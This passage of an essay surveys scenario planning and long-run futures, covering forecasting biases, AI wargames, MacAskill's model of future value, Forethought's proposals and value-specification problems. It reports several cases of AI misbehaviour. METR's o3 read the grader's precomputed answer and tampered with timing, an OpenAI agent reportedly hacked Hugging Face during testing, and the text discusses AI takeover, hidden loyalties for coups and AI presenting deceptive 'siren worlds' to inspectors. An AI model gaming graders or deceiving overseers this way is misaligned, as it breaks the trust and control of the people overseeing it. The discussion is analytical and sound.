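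Confidence doesn't fully measure improvement, because someone can be just as confident in a better plan. At a third workshop, 27 experts chose how to fund 13 types of infrastructure. Before the exercise, 65% of their recommendations were to commit to specific projects, the least flexible option. Afterwards this fell to 50%, while the share for the two most flexible options rose from 20% to 34%.

None of the three workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed advice from everyone present. A day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. Some judgements would have changed anyway, because people rarely give identical answers several days apart. Nobody knows yet whether the flexible plans were better, since keeping money uncommitted can delay projects that a region needs whatever happens.

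The morning sessions give a reason to be careful about using a single scenario. At the port, among changed judgements about investments that suited the scenario the expert had studied, 63% became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. This result is partly circular, because the experts' own votes helped determine which investments suited the scenario. But chance decided which scenario each expert studied, so chance may have influenced what they advised the port to build.

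Scenarios also seemed to have the least effect on the people who were most certain. At the port, experts who began completely certain of a judgement changed it 37% of the time, compared with 71% overall. Phadnis and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect how they measured change, since someone already completely certain can't become more so. If the effect is real, scenarios may be least helpful to the most overconfident people, who most need them.

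### Probabilities that add up to more than 100%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a different problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When experts imagined in detail how various political futures could come about, they gave so many of them a substantial chance that the probabilities added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts who draw on many ideas, whom Tetlock calls foxes, were especially prone to this because they found it easy to see how each story might come true. In most of the book's studies, foxes predict politics better than hedgehogs, who explain events with one big theory, and the economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib (2006), calls the chapter on scenarios a fascinating exception.

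Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory (1994) explains how this can happen. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and people judge its probability by comparing that support with the support for the alternative:

judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

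Here s(A) and s(B) are the support for A and B. Under the theory, a broad description also usually gets less support than its parts get in total when named separately. For example, "heart disease, cancer or another illness" brings more to mind than "natural causes", although both cover the same deaths.

Suppose someone wants to know who will hold power in a thousand years, and the only possibilities are one authority, a binding alliance or many independent powers. When they consider all three together, the levels of support are 3, 3 and 4, so they judge the probabilities to be 30%, 30% and 40%. But suppose they instead compare each scenario, one at a time, only with "something else".

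| Scenario | Its support | Support for "something else" | Judged probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One authority | 3 | 4.5 | 40% |
| A binding alliance | 3 | 4.5 | 40% |
| Many independent powers | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The three answers add up to 130%. In the first row, "something else" would have a support of 7 if the person thought of both alternatives by name, but it gets only 4.5 because the question doesn't name them. Each answer looks reasonable by itself, because a 40% chance of one authority leaves a 60% chance of something else. The person won't notice the problem without adding up all three. The same effect may also have contributed to the inflated ratings for AI timelines in Kilian and colleagues' survey.

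The same theory explains the car experiment. Removing a branch hides its causes inside "all other problems", where they get less support. Adding scenarios to a map gives more support to futures that people had left under a vague heading. This makes estimates more accurate if people had been neglecting those futures, but less accurate if they had already given them enough weight.

Schoemaker saw scenario exercises as a way to use one bias, the conjunction fallacy, against another, overconfidence. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a detailed story more likely than a simpler one that it includes, and they do this often. For example, "AI causes mass unemployment and then a revolution" can't be more likely than "AI causes mass unemployment", but the extra detail can make it more convincing. A planner can therefore use vivid stories to make an overconfident executive take other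 futures seriously. However, the two errors may not be the same size, so the executive could end up believing too strongly in whichever story is most vivid.

Dividing each answer by 1.3 corrects a total of 130%, giving about 31%, 31% and 38%. *Boosting intelligence analysts judgment accuracy* describes a test of a more sophisticated correction with professional analysts. Their probabilities also changed when a possibility was split into parts, and a standard method for comparing hypotheses didn't make them more accurate. But adjusting each analyst's answers to be consistent, then combining the answers of several analysts, reduced their average error by 61%.

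This correction can't account for a future that nobody listed. If civilization might also collapse and leave no lasting powers, making the three scenarios add up to 100% gives that outcome a probability of zero. People who want probabilities therefore need to search for missing futures before they adjust the numbers, and keep some probability for any they still haven't thought of.

### Games and stories about AI

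The think tank RAND has run hundreds of "Day After AGI" exercises through its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI to prepare policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. In each one, participants face a crisis connected with advanced AI, discuss it with someone playing the National Security Advisor, and recommend a response to the US president.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that China's leaders will spend $200 billion trying to build AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company says that its system has passed a threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

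Participants soon realised they needed to know whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. Their disagreements were also informative. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about losing to China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.

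This is useful because it shows which beliefs a policy dispute depends on. But the summary doesn't compare participants with similar people who hadn't played, so it can't show that the game improved anyone's judgement. People who already feared China may have recommended what they would have recommended before the game. The format also limits what the exercise can reveal about missing options, because participants discussed courses of action that their staffs presented. The experiments on alternatives suggest that such a list may leave out many good ones.

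Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which people play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. Shahar Avin, one of its creators, has surveyed ways of exploring the future of AI. In *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Beard and Hobson (2024) summarise his view that role-play has significant potential and deserves more work. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew lessons from facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. In these games, races between players often made the situation unstable, players made international agreements but struggled to keep them robust, and cybersecurity mattered a great deal.

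These patterns suggest questions to investigate, such as how an agreement could survive when one side suspects cheating. They are weaker evidence about what real governments would do, because the designers decide how fast AI advances, how easily players can steal it, and what happens when they cooperate. Facilitators' observations also can't show how players' judgement would have developed without the game.

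*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells one detailed story about the next few years instead of surveying many possibilities. In it, AI takes over more and more of AI research, and superintelligence soon follows. The story then splits into two endings. In one, developers keep racing and AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, they slow down and keep control, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power. The project ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than a hundred people while writing the story, and has since run games that start partway through it.

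A detailed scenario story can make a possibility easier to take seriously, and it can expose a gap in a causal argument because the writers have to decide what happens next. But the conjunction fallacy makes people overrate the likelihood of vivid, detailed stories. If players start from the story and reach one of its endings, that is not independent evidence for the ending, because they began with the story's assumptions. Persuading players of the story's ideas doesn't show that their judgement has improved either. A fair test would compare the players with people who had spent the same time on several different scenarios, or on the same facts without a story.

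Language models can now write hundreds of scenarios in the time a workshop takes to write four. Haqq-Misra and colleagues' work with Claude wasn't designed to measure whether the model found futures that people would have missed, but Bond and colleagues' method could measure this. People would list the futures or options they considered important, then read a model's list and mark what they had overlooked. Adding some plausible-sounding nonsense to the model's list would show whether people were only agreeing with fluent writing.

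### From internships to the next thousand years

The experiments on omissions are the most likely to apply to the long run. If people overlook half of what they want from an internship after a week's thought, they will probably not do better when they describe a good civilization. But showing them a list of possible aims may help less. A student can recognise "helps me develop my leadership skills" as a personal aim, but few people have settled wishes about a world of digital minds, so they would find it much harder to recognise what they would want there. The researchers could also prepare their lists with help from people who had made similar decisions, whereas nobody has lived in a world after superintelligence.

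The evidence about confidence is harder to apply because the experiments conflict even on familiar subjects, and their longest forecasts extended about fifty years ahead. The AI exercises cover shorter periods. "Two Moonshots" gives China twelve months, and *AI 2027* covers only a few years in detail. These exercises may help officials prepare for a crisis, but they provide almost no evidence on whether people can judge which of several far-future civilizations would be best.

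Organisers could learn more from the games they already run by randomly assigning half of the participants to answer a questionnaire just before the game and the other half just afterwards. Any large difference between the groups would probably be an effect of the session. To separate the effect of the game from that of an ordinary discussion, they would need another group that discussed the subject for the same length of time without playing. Nobody can check a forecast for the year 3000, but researchers could measure how many options people found, how good independent judges thought those options were, and whether the probabilities people gave added up to 100%.

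## Which neglected options has surveying futures brought to light?

The students who overlooked half of what they wanted from an internship could still recognise it on a list. Surveying possible futures might similarly help people notice options they have missed, in four ways. They can reason back from a good outcome to what would bring it about. They can sort existing positions into a table and notice a box with almost nobody in it. They can find an action that helps in nearly every future, or an early choice on which many futures depend.

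### Reasoning back from a good outcome

Most planning for advanced AI starts from the dangers. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* recommends also starting from good outcomes and working back to the decisions and institutions that could lead to them.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, reasons from good outcomes with a simple model, which he set out with Philip Trammell:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

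S is the chance of getting through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless, such as human extinction. F is the expected value of the future if people get through, on a scale from 0, if life from Earth dies out, to 1, for a future better than all but one in 10,000 of those that might happen. MacAskill thinks S is above 0.8 and F is below 0.1, so 0.8 and 0.1 can serve as example values.

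| | S | F | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Survival becomes certain | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Survivors achieve three times as much | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

Making survival certain adds 0.02. Raising F to 0.3 adds 0.16, eight times as much, although it leaves a one-in-five chance of catastrophe and a future far below the best. Raising F from 0.1 to just 0.125 would do as much good as removing all the risk. Someone who thinks only about preventing disasters would miss the option of improving the futures in which people survive.

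The comparison depends on F being low. MacAskill defends that assumption by arguing that great futures are a narrow target. If S were 0.65 and F were 0.5, removing all the risk would add 0.175 and achieving the best future would add 0.325, less than twice as much.

The model also assumes that nearly all the value at stake lies in the far future, that a catastrophe leaves almost none of it, and that nothing people do now changes the chance of surviving later centuries. It covers only how good the outcome is, and MacAskill accepts that people have other reasons to prevent extinction, including obligations to those alive today. The model compares the sizes of two problems but leaves out how hard each is to solve, and nobody knows whether tripling F would be easier than removing the risk of extinction.

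S and F may also be connected, because a world that only just avoids catastrophe is probably badly run in other ways. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that our world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19% of the best future's value if it survived, while the badly run world has a 38% risk and would achieve 1%. The average risk is 20%, but 95% of it comes from the badly run world. Preventing a catastrophe would therefore usually save a badly run world, and the average future saved would be worth 1.9% of the best one. Removing all the risk would add 0.38% of the best future's value, compared with 2% if S and F were independent.

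They invented these numbers to illustrate the point, and they also give a reason the connection might run the other way. If AI turns out to need very little computing power, an AI takeover becomes more likely, but the same computers could also do more good in a future where people survive.

### A box with almost nobody in it

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort people's views of AI rather than possible futures. Their chart plots how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and the inertia of large organisations.

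Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to remove these obstacles. Some of the industry's strongest critics agree, which is why they concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people take the obstacles seriously but want to keep existing institutions as they are and make AI fit them. Kapoor and colleagues found few people who take both the technology and the obstacles seriously, so they started a research organisation, STABL, to do so.

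In medicine, for example, enthusiasts claim that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptics are right about the obstacle but should also ask whether trials could be faster, for instance if computer simulations replaced some of the testing or regulators changed their procedures. Neither people who expect the obstacle to vanish nor people who expect it to stay have much reason to work on speeding up trials.

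Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the box isn't quite empty. MacAskill, for example, expects very fast progress in AI but also expects human trials to delay new drugs. The chart also didn't lead its makers to their position. Narayanan and Kapoor had already presented AI as transformative but comparable to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The chart seems to have helped them explain their view and persuade others to join them.

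An empty box is a reason to ask why nobody holds that position, and sometimes the answer will be that the position is wrong. For example, if superintelligence really could get round every obstacle, reforming drug trials would achieve little.

### Actions that help in nearly every future

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* compares the five clusters of hopeful visions and notes that nearly all of them need better tools for reasoning and coordination. If abundance is to make states cooperate, they need an easy way to strike bargains. Communities with different values need to settle disputes to live side by side, and a society that postpones its biggest decisions needs to use the time to think well. People can therefore support these tools without agreeing on which vision they prefer.

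Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, suggests tools such as AI that checks facts, makes forecasts, advises politicians or helps with diplomacy. An independent agency could rate AI models on whether they give sound reasons, avoid statements that are true but misleading, and leave their users better informed. Donors could also pay for AI to research big strategic questions as soon as it can do this well, so that the results arrive before governments make their most important decisions. MacAskill guesses that society is more likely to rely too little on AI advice than too much, because officials may distrust it, procurement rules may block it, and events may move too fast for people to adopt it.

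However, all five clusters are hopeful. The last column of the regret table in an earlier section reversed the choice between two strategies, and considering bad futures could reverse the choice here too. Negotiating tools could help a small group organise a coup, and a dictator could use forecasts to find opponents before they act. Forethought also warns that AI might become so persuasive that whoever used it first would gain power over everyone else. The case for giving many people access to these tools is therefore stronger than the case for simply developing them sooner.

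### Early choices on which many futures depend

The Sun gives off roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that captured even a small part of the rest could outgrow all its rivals without attacking anyone. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system, so whoever decides how to divide them may decide most of what happens afterwards. Forethought thinks the likely rule at present is "seizers keepers", under which whoever arrives first keeps what they take.

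An alternative is to restrict such claims before anyone can make them. The Outer Space Treaty refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", singling out the Moon even though the rest of the solar system contains vastly more resources. A new law or treaty could bar anyone from owning anything beyond the solar system without international agreement. Other limits could take effect only under certain conditions, such as when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

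Forethought suggests that negotiators could add a clause about other stars with little opposition, because hardly anyone expects it to matter soon. By the time its importance is clear, expansion may be only a few years away, and powerful companies or states may already have plans they want to protect. Smaller decisions, such as who may mine an asteroid, could also set precedents.

But a clause can't restrain a country that has already grown more powerful than everyone else combined. The clause would help most if several similarly strong powers were still negotiating and needed a starting point. If only law-abiding states followed the rule, it might even help states that ignored it get ahead.

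Another early choice is how long the first big agreements about AI should last. Advanced AI might enforce an agreement indefinitely, so a mistake in it could be permanent. Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law should end after 19 years. The limit could be set in computation instead of years, since fast AI systems might bring about a great deal of change in two decades.

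This approach has worked at least once, for Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites. The countries that created it began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Forethought thinks this approach would suit decisions that nobody yet knows how to make well, such as which rights to give AI systems and how to divide up space.

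The people who draft such agreements would have to decide what happens if members don't renew them. If a temporary treaty banned claims on other stars and renewal required every member's consent, a country that wanted to claim them could refuse and wait for the ban to end. An expiry date also gives little protection if one member has become strong enough in the meantime to dictate the new terms.

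### More proposals for a better future

Several of the many other ideas in *How to Make the Future Better* are meant to stop a small group from taking control. Forethought describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to institutions, somebody could build in a loyalty that others can't detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is good at strategy or cyberattacks. Possible defences include training AI to obey the law, buying military AI from several suppliers, and limiting what even a company's senior executives can do with its systems. To spread power between countries, US allies could build more of the factories that make advanced chips, which would give them something to bargain with.

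Governments could also try to slow AI development once AI starts to speed it up. Forethought thinks the United States and China might both want this despite their rivalry, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten the people in charge. If either side broke an agreement to slow down, the other's spies would probably find out.

Other ideas concern the AI systems themselves. Developers usually want AI to accept correction, but they could also try to give it good values. An AI with good values might give leaders honest advice instead of flattering them. If it ever took power, it might let people live well on Earth while it used resources elsewhere. Forethought also wants people to discuss whether AI systems should be able to own property, earn money or vote, not only whether they can suffer.

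Groups of people will make many of the biggest decisions, and most democracies still ask voters to choose only one candidate. Researchers have long recommended better methods, such as approval voting, which lets people support as many candidates as they like. The essay also recommends preventing wars and pandemics that would kill billions without ending humanity, partly because such disasters might destroy democracies and leave the survivors less willing to cooperate.

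Some of these proposals conflict. A single international project would make it easier to slow AI down but would also concentrate power. Giving AI systems rights too early might make them harder to control, and an AI with strong moral views might not accept correction. MacAskill expects many of the ideas to prove misguided or even harmful, so the essay is more useful as a list of ideas to investigate than as a plan to carry out.

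### Options that need several technologies at once

In the series *AI Prospects*, Drexler argues that people miss opportunities when they analyse each new technology by itself. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which summarises the series, applies this argument to the arms race over AI. Drexler starts from a good outcome and works back to what it would require.

Two states that fear each other might become so rich through AI that conquest would hardly be worth the risk, as in the abundance cluster of hopeful visions. But wealth doesn't protect a state from attack. Better inspections could show that its rival isn't preparing one, though the state would still want some protection in case the inspectors missed something. If it built defences, its rival might suspect that they were really weapons.

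Together, these developments might give both states a way out of the race. AI-run factories could build defences quickly and on a huge scale, inspections could confirm that they were only defences, and both sides would have plenty to lose from a war. Drexler thinks governments could switch to this strategy even after years of competition, provided that somebody had prepared it. Analysts could do that without their leaders' approval, so that a plan was ready when the race began to look too dangerous.

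This option is easy to overlook because no single technology makes it possible. It could also fail if any part were missing. Factories that can quickly produce defences can presumably produce weapons just as quickly, so inspectors would have to keep up with both. The option also requires AI that people can direct. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an admiring guide, calls the refusal to think of AI as humanlike a cornerstone of Drexler's perspective. Drexler expects people to divide large projects into limited tasks for many specialised systems, and to choose between the plans they propose. If companies instead build independent agents with long-term goals, much of the argument no longer applies. Drexler says governments could take this route but doesn't predict that they will.

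### Different parts of the cosmos for different values

*Stratified Utopia* looks for an option by comparing what people with different values need. People who care about raising children, seeing friends and visiting holy sites mostly need the Earth and its surroundings. Someone who wants as much wellbeing as possible in the universe needs an enormous amount of matter but doesn't mind where it is. They could therefore divide the cosmos, with everyday values shaping the region near Earth and more exotic values shaping distant galaxies. The author estimates that each side could get about 99% of what it wants.

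The essay describes ten layers. The innermost is a world like ours without extreme poverty or factory farming. In layers further out, people live for centuries, redesign their bodies or live in simulations. The outermost layers may contain nothing recognisably human, only matter arranged to produce as much value as possible according to some theory.

The author gives something like this about a 5% chance because it depends on four conditions. Resources must go to whoever values them most, people with each kind of values must have similar influence when they divide the cosmos, the two groups must still want different things at that point, and the division must last. If the four conditions were independent and equally likely, each would have about a 47% chance. The first could come about through trade, negotiation or even war, since each side would fight hardest for what it most wanted. The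 third might fail if people compete for status by owning galaxies, or if conversations with superintelligent AI change what they care about.

Most people would also care, for moral reasons, if somebody filled a distant galaxy with suffering, even if they never planned to go there. The essay describes one such possibility, a "stratified dystopia" in which every layer is a different kind of torment. The two sides would therefore need some common rules, but those near Earth might have to wait billions of years to find out whether anyone in a distant galaxy had broken them.

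Nobody can choose stratified utopia today, but the scenario suggests a reason to stop the first arrivals from claiming everything. People can't trade distant galaxies for guarantees about Earth if somebody else already owns both. The treaty clause about other stars would help keep such a trade possible.

### How neglected these options are

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) estimates in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* that about ten people work specifically on increasing the chance of a near-best future. The blogger works for Forethought and so probably knows most of them, but also has a reason to think the work deserves more attention. The estimate leaves out people who might improve the long-run future while aiming at something else, such as campaigners for justice.

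MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on improving the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival. They argue that people already want to survive and will spend more on it as the dangers become clearer. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, a 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that kills every American would be worth over $1 trillion. Few people care nearly as much about how someone will use another galaxy. This is a good reason to expect neglect, but it isn't based on a count of the money or workers devoted to each problem.

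Some of the proposals belong to fields where many people already work, and only part of the problem lacks attention.

| Subject | What people already do | What Forethought considers neglected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autocracy | Many people defend democracy | Preventing coups that rely on AI |
| Voting | Researchers have studied better methods for decades | Getting major institutions to adopt them |
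| AI rights | People debate whether AI can be conscious or suffer | Property, pay and political rights |
| Space | Experts debate small-scale uses of resources | Rules for very rapid expansion |

It is harder to show that anyone needed a survey to find these options. More than two centuries ago, Jefferson wanted laws to expire. In 2025, Forethought recommended AI tools for reasoning, before the 2026 survey found that they would help in nearly every hopeful vision. In both cases, thinking about the long-run future gave people a new reason to use an existing idea. The clause about other stars looks more like a discovery, since someone concerned only with the next decade of asteroid mining would be unlikely to think of it.

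A survey can also show readers an option that is new to them, even if other people already knew about it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reports that *Better Futures* "pretty dramatically" changed their mind about what was most worth doing, but this is the account of one enthusiastic reader who later joined the organisation. Nobody seems to have asked a group of policy experts to list their options before and after reading such a survey.

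### Whether anyone can make progress

People may neglect these options because they don't know how to pursue them. David Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argues that we know the most likely causes of extinction and have at least some ways to reduce them. By contrast, the set of good futures is vast and poorly explored, and no single change would improve them all. An action that helps in one future might do harm in another, and nobody knows which future is more likely. There is also little historical evidence that people can deliberately steer a civilization over many centuries.

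In the comments, one reader answers that campaigners have often improved the future by changing something in the present, such as by abolishing slavery or winning votes for women. This supports proposals that require a definite change in the law. Another reader suggests that people could build powerful AI whose goals never change and let it shape the future. Manheim replies that making such an AI safe is the alignment problem, which people already work on to prevent extinction. He adds that giving a powerful AI simple goals would almost guarantee a terrible outcome.

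MacAskill and Trammell agree that tractability is the weakest part of their case. They guess that improving the future is 10 to 100 times less tractable than improving the chance of survival. A single company or charity can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for space or AI rights need governments to agree. Some people would also oppose the work because they would profit from AI systems without rights. Superintelligent AI may later make today's research on these questions obsolete, or arrive before the research has achieved anything.

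Their main reply is that preventing AI takeover and engineered pandemics looked just as hopeless to them a decade ago, but research and new organisations gave people useful things to do. They think the same could happen here if people start with smaller versions of the problems, such as which values to give current AI systems or who may mine an asteroid.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubts that the earlier work succeeded and asks whether we are safer now. The challenge is fair, because a field can grow without reducing the danger. AI safety is also a favourable example, since people rarely mention fields that made no progress. And safety researchers can at least test how a current model behaves, whereas no one can check whether a treaty clause has improved the far future.

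MacAskill and Trammell also argue that problems seldom differ enormously in difficulty. If doubling the effort solves a tenth of a typical problem, then a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, for the same progress. They think such cases are rare unless a problem is impossible in principle or nobody has a plan of attack. But Manheim objects that nobody has a good plan for improving the far future, so this argument won't persuade anyone who shares that objection.

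The objection applies to some proposals more than others. Diplomats know how to write an expiry date or a clause about other stars, though they can't be sure what either would eventually achieve. Nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligent AI good values, or which rights would let humans and digital minds live well together. For those questions, MacAskill's reply mainly justifies paying some people to find out whether progress is possible.

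## How precisely can a future be specified?

Before people can give an AI good values, they have to describe what they want, and any description leaves most details of the world unspecified. A specification is a description or rule meant to pick out the futures people want and exclude the others. If possible futures differed in only 30 yes-or-no features, there would be 2^30 of them, or a little over a billion. A specification that fixed 10 of those features would still allow 2^20 futures, or a little over a million. Fixing one more feature would halve that number, but real futures differ in far more than 30 ways.

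Many of the open features don't matter, such as which front doors are green. But suppose 5 of the 20 do matter, and only one answer to each is acceptable. Then 2^15, or 32,768, of the remaining futures are acceptable. That is one in 32, so a future chosen at random from those remaining would have about a 3% chance of being acceptable.

### What happens to everything outside the goal

A powerful optimiser, meaning a system that is very good at finding whatever scores highest on a goal, settles the open features in whatever way best serves that goal. Suppose people ask such a system to make the average healthy life as long as possible. If mountain climbing shortens the average person's life by one minute, the system will stop it. Freedom isn't part of the goal, so no loss of freedom can outweigh that minute. The system will leave the colours of front doors as they are unless they affect people's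 health, for example because green paint harms the lungs.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a machine, the Outcome Pump, that resets time until a chosen event happens. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you use a wheelchair and can't go in. The machine doesn't understand English, so you show it her photograph and set it so that time is less likely to reset the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The machine also has a regret button and makes any future in which you press it extremely unlikely, so a burning beam kills you before you can reach the button.

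If you forbid explosions, your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each new rule blocks one route to the goal and leaves the others open. You want her alive, unburned, not terrified, and still in touch with her friends. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a stranger. People don't notice how much they have left out, because they never think of plans they would find horrible. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

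Which outcome is more likely depends on how powerful the machine is. Suppose that without the machine, a rescue by a firefighter would be a thousand times as likely as the explosion. The explosion throws your mother farther, so the machine lets time continue more often after it. If time continues ten times as often after the explosion as after the rescue, the rescue is still a hundred times as likely. If time continues a million times as often, the explosion becomes a thousand times as likely as the rescue. A badly worded wish can therefore be fairly safe with a weak optimiser but deadly with a strong one.

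Yudkowsky developed the argument about AI in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). He thinks the many things people value don't reduce to happiness or any other single quantity. Arbital's online encyclopedia article *Complexity of value* illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which includes pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. According to the article, nobody could write the list as a single page of code, because many items seem to have no simple definition that separates the valuable kind from the worthless kind.

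A specification that covered everything on the list except novelty might lead an optimiser to find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. Some omissions would do less harm. If the specification left out reputation, people might still be glad to live in the resulting future. The harm depends on how much an optimiser can gain on the specified values by sacrificing the missing one. Arbital also concedes that nobody can prove values are complex without first settling what makes things valuable.

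Even a complete list might not be enough. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* discusses proofs that seem to show that no formal definition of a good outcome for a population can fit all our strong moral intuitions. Those proofs are mainly about how to rank futures that someone has already described.

### Picking the future that looks best

People might try to avoid writing a specification by having an AI show them many detailed futures and choosing the one they like most. In 2014, the researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that this is dangerous. People can inspect only a tiny part of a civilization, so a future could pass all their checks and still contain enormous suffering where they didn't look. He called such a future a siren world. A malicious AI could design one, but a thorough search could also find one that nobody designed.

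Other futures have no terrible hidden flaws but look better to inspectors than they are. For example, one world might contain happy people who do as they please, and another might contain puppets that can appear to feel anything. If the inspectors rank worlds by how happy everyone looks, they will rank the puppet world higher, because really happy people sometimes argue, get bored or don't smile.

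To see how searching causes the problem, suppose there are a million futures and inspectors score each one out of 100. Ten thousand are good and score between 70 and 90. Ten are siren worlds, which score 99 because everything in them serves to impress the inspectors. The rest score below 70.

| How people choose | Chance of getting a siren world |
| --- | --- |
| The highest score among all million futures | 100% |
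| The highest score among 100,000 futures picked at random | 65% |
| The highest score among 1,000 futures picked at random | 1% |
| Any future that scores at least 70, picked at random | 0.1% |

The inspectors are equally skilled in every row. Searching more widely makes the result worse because it is more likely to turn up the rare futures they misjudge.

Armstrong therefore suggested accepting a good enough future, for instance by taking the first one that passes. Another suggestion was to consider only the futures that would follow from a limited set of real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions give about 33.6 million futures, probably too few to include a siren world. People would also choose decisions they had reason to think important, so the resulting futures are more likely to include an acceptable one than a random sample of the same size.

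This works in the example because good futures are a thousand times as common as siren worlds. If only ten of the million were good, half of the futures scoring at least 70 would be siren worlds, and a random sample of 1,000 would usually contain neither kind. Armstrong guessed that people might have to search at least a trillion random futures to find good ones, and nobody knows how many siren worlds would be among those searched.

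People also gain little by taking the first acceptable future if an AI optimizing for approval decides which one to show first. And settling for less of one thing doesn't automatically provide more of another. If an AI only has to raise the average healthy life to 150 years and can do so without banning mountain climbing, the target gives it no reason to impose a ban, but no reason to protect mountain climbers either.

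### If an AI understands what people mean

Unlike the Outcome Pump, which understands nothing, current AI systems usually understand requests very well. If you ask one how to get your mother out of a burning building, it won't suggest blowing up the gas main. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, agrees that language models are good at doing what people mean and that this helps, but doubts that it solves the problem in the end.

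An AI can understand what people want without being motivated to do it. In 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his essay explaining that it concerns what an AI would have to want, and was never meant to show that an AI couldn't understand human values. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described a case in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program. The program o3 wrote found the correct answer that the grading software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing. This technically met the goal of a right answer in very little time, but the program was useless to anyone who needed the calculation. When METR asked o3 about such tricks, the model acknowledged that they weren't what the user wanted.

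More capable models still have this kind of problem. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (October 2026) mentions that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. CNA gives this as an example of how advanced models can break rules while pursuing the goals people give them.

People sometimes haven't decided what they want an AI to do. Someone might ask an AI to preserve democracy for the next million years without having thought about how voting should work if voters can copy themselves. Reminding people of aims they have forgotten, like the ones students left out when they chose internships, wouldn't be enough here. The AI would have to work out what they would decide if they thought about it, and somebody would have to specify how it should do that.

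### Naming a procedure instead of an outcome

Indirect specification means describing a procedure for choosing the outcome instead of the outcome itself. The family with the restaurant may be unable to agree on what it should be like in twenty years, but they might agree to let the daughter decide after she has run it for two. Constitutions similarly establish who can make laws without listing every law. A short procedure can lead to a complicated result that nobody could have written down in advance. But procedures can also leave things out, such as what happens if the daughter quits after a year.

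The best-known indirect specification for AI comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is box B, because Fred would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

Under the proposal, an AI would model every living person's mind and estimate what each of them would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wish they were. The estimate would also assume that they had "grown up farther together", meaning that they had developed through contact with others instead of alone. The AI would leave out any desires that people wouldn't want it to count.

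People might reverse a decision if they became more like the person they wish to be. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says the reason is that Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred of Steve, although he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI wouldn't count the killing as part of his volition.

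Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust such an estimate.

| Measure | What it means | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | How hard it is to predict what the person would want | There is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | How much the person's wishes contradict each other | Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the result to the person today | Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, so the distance is short |

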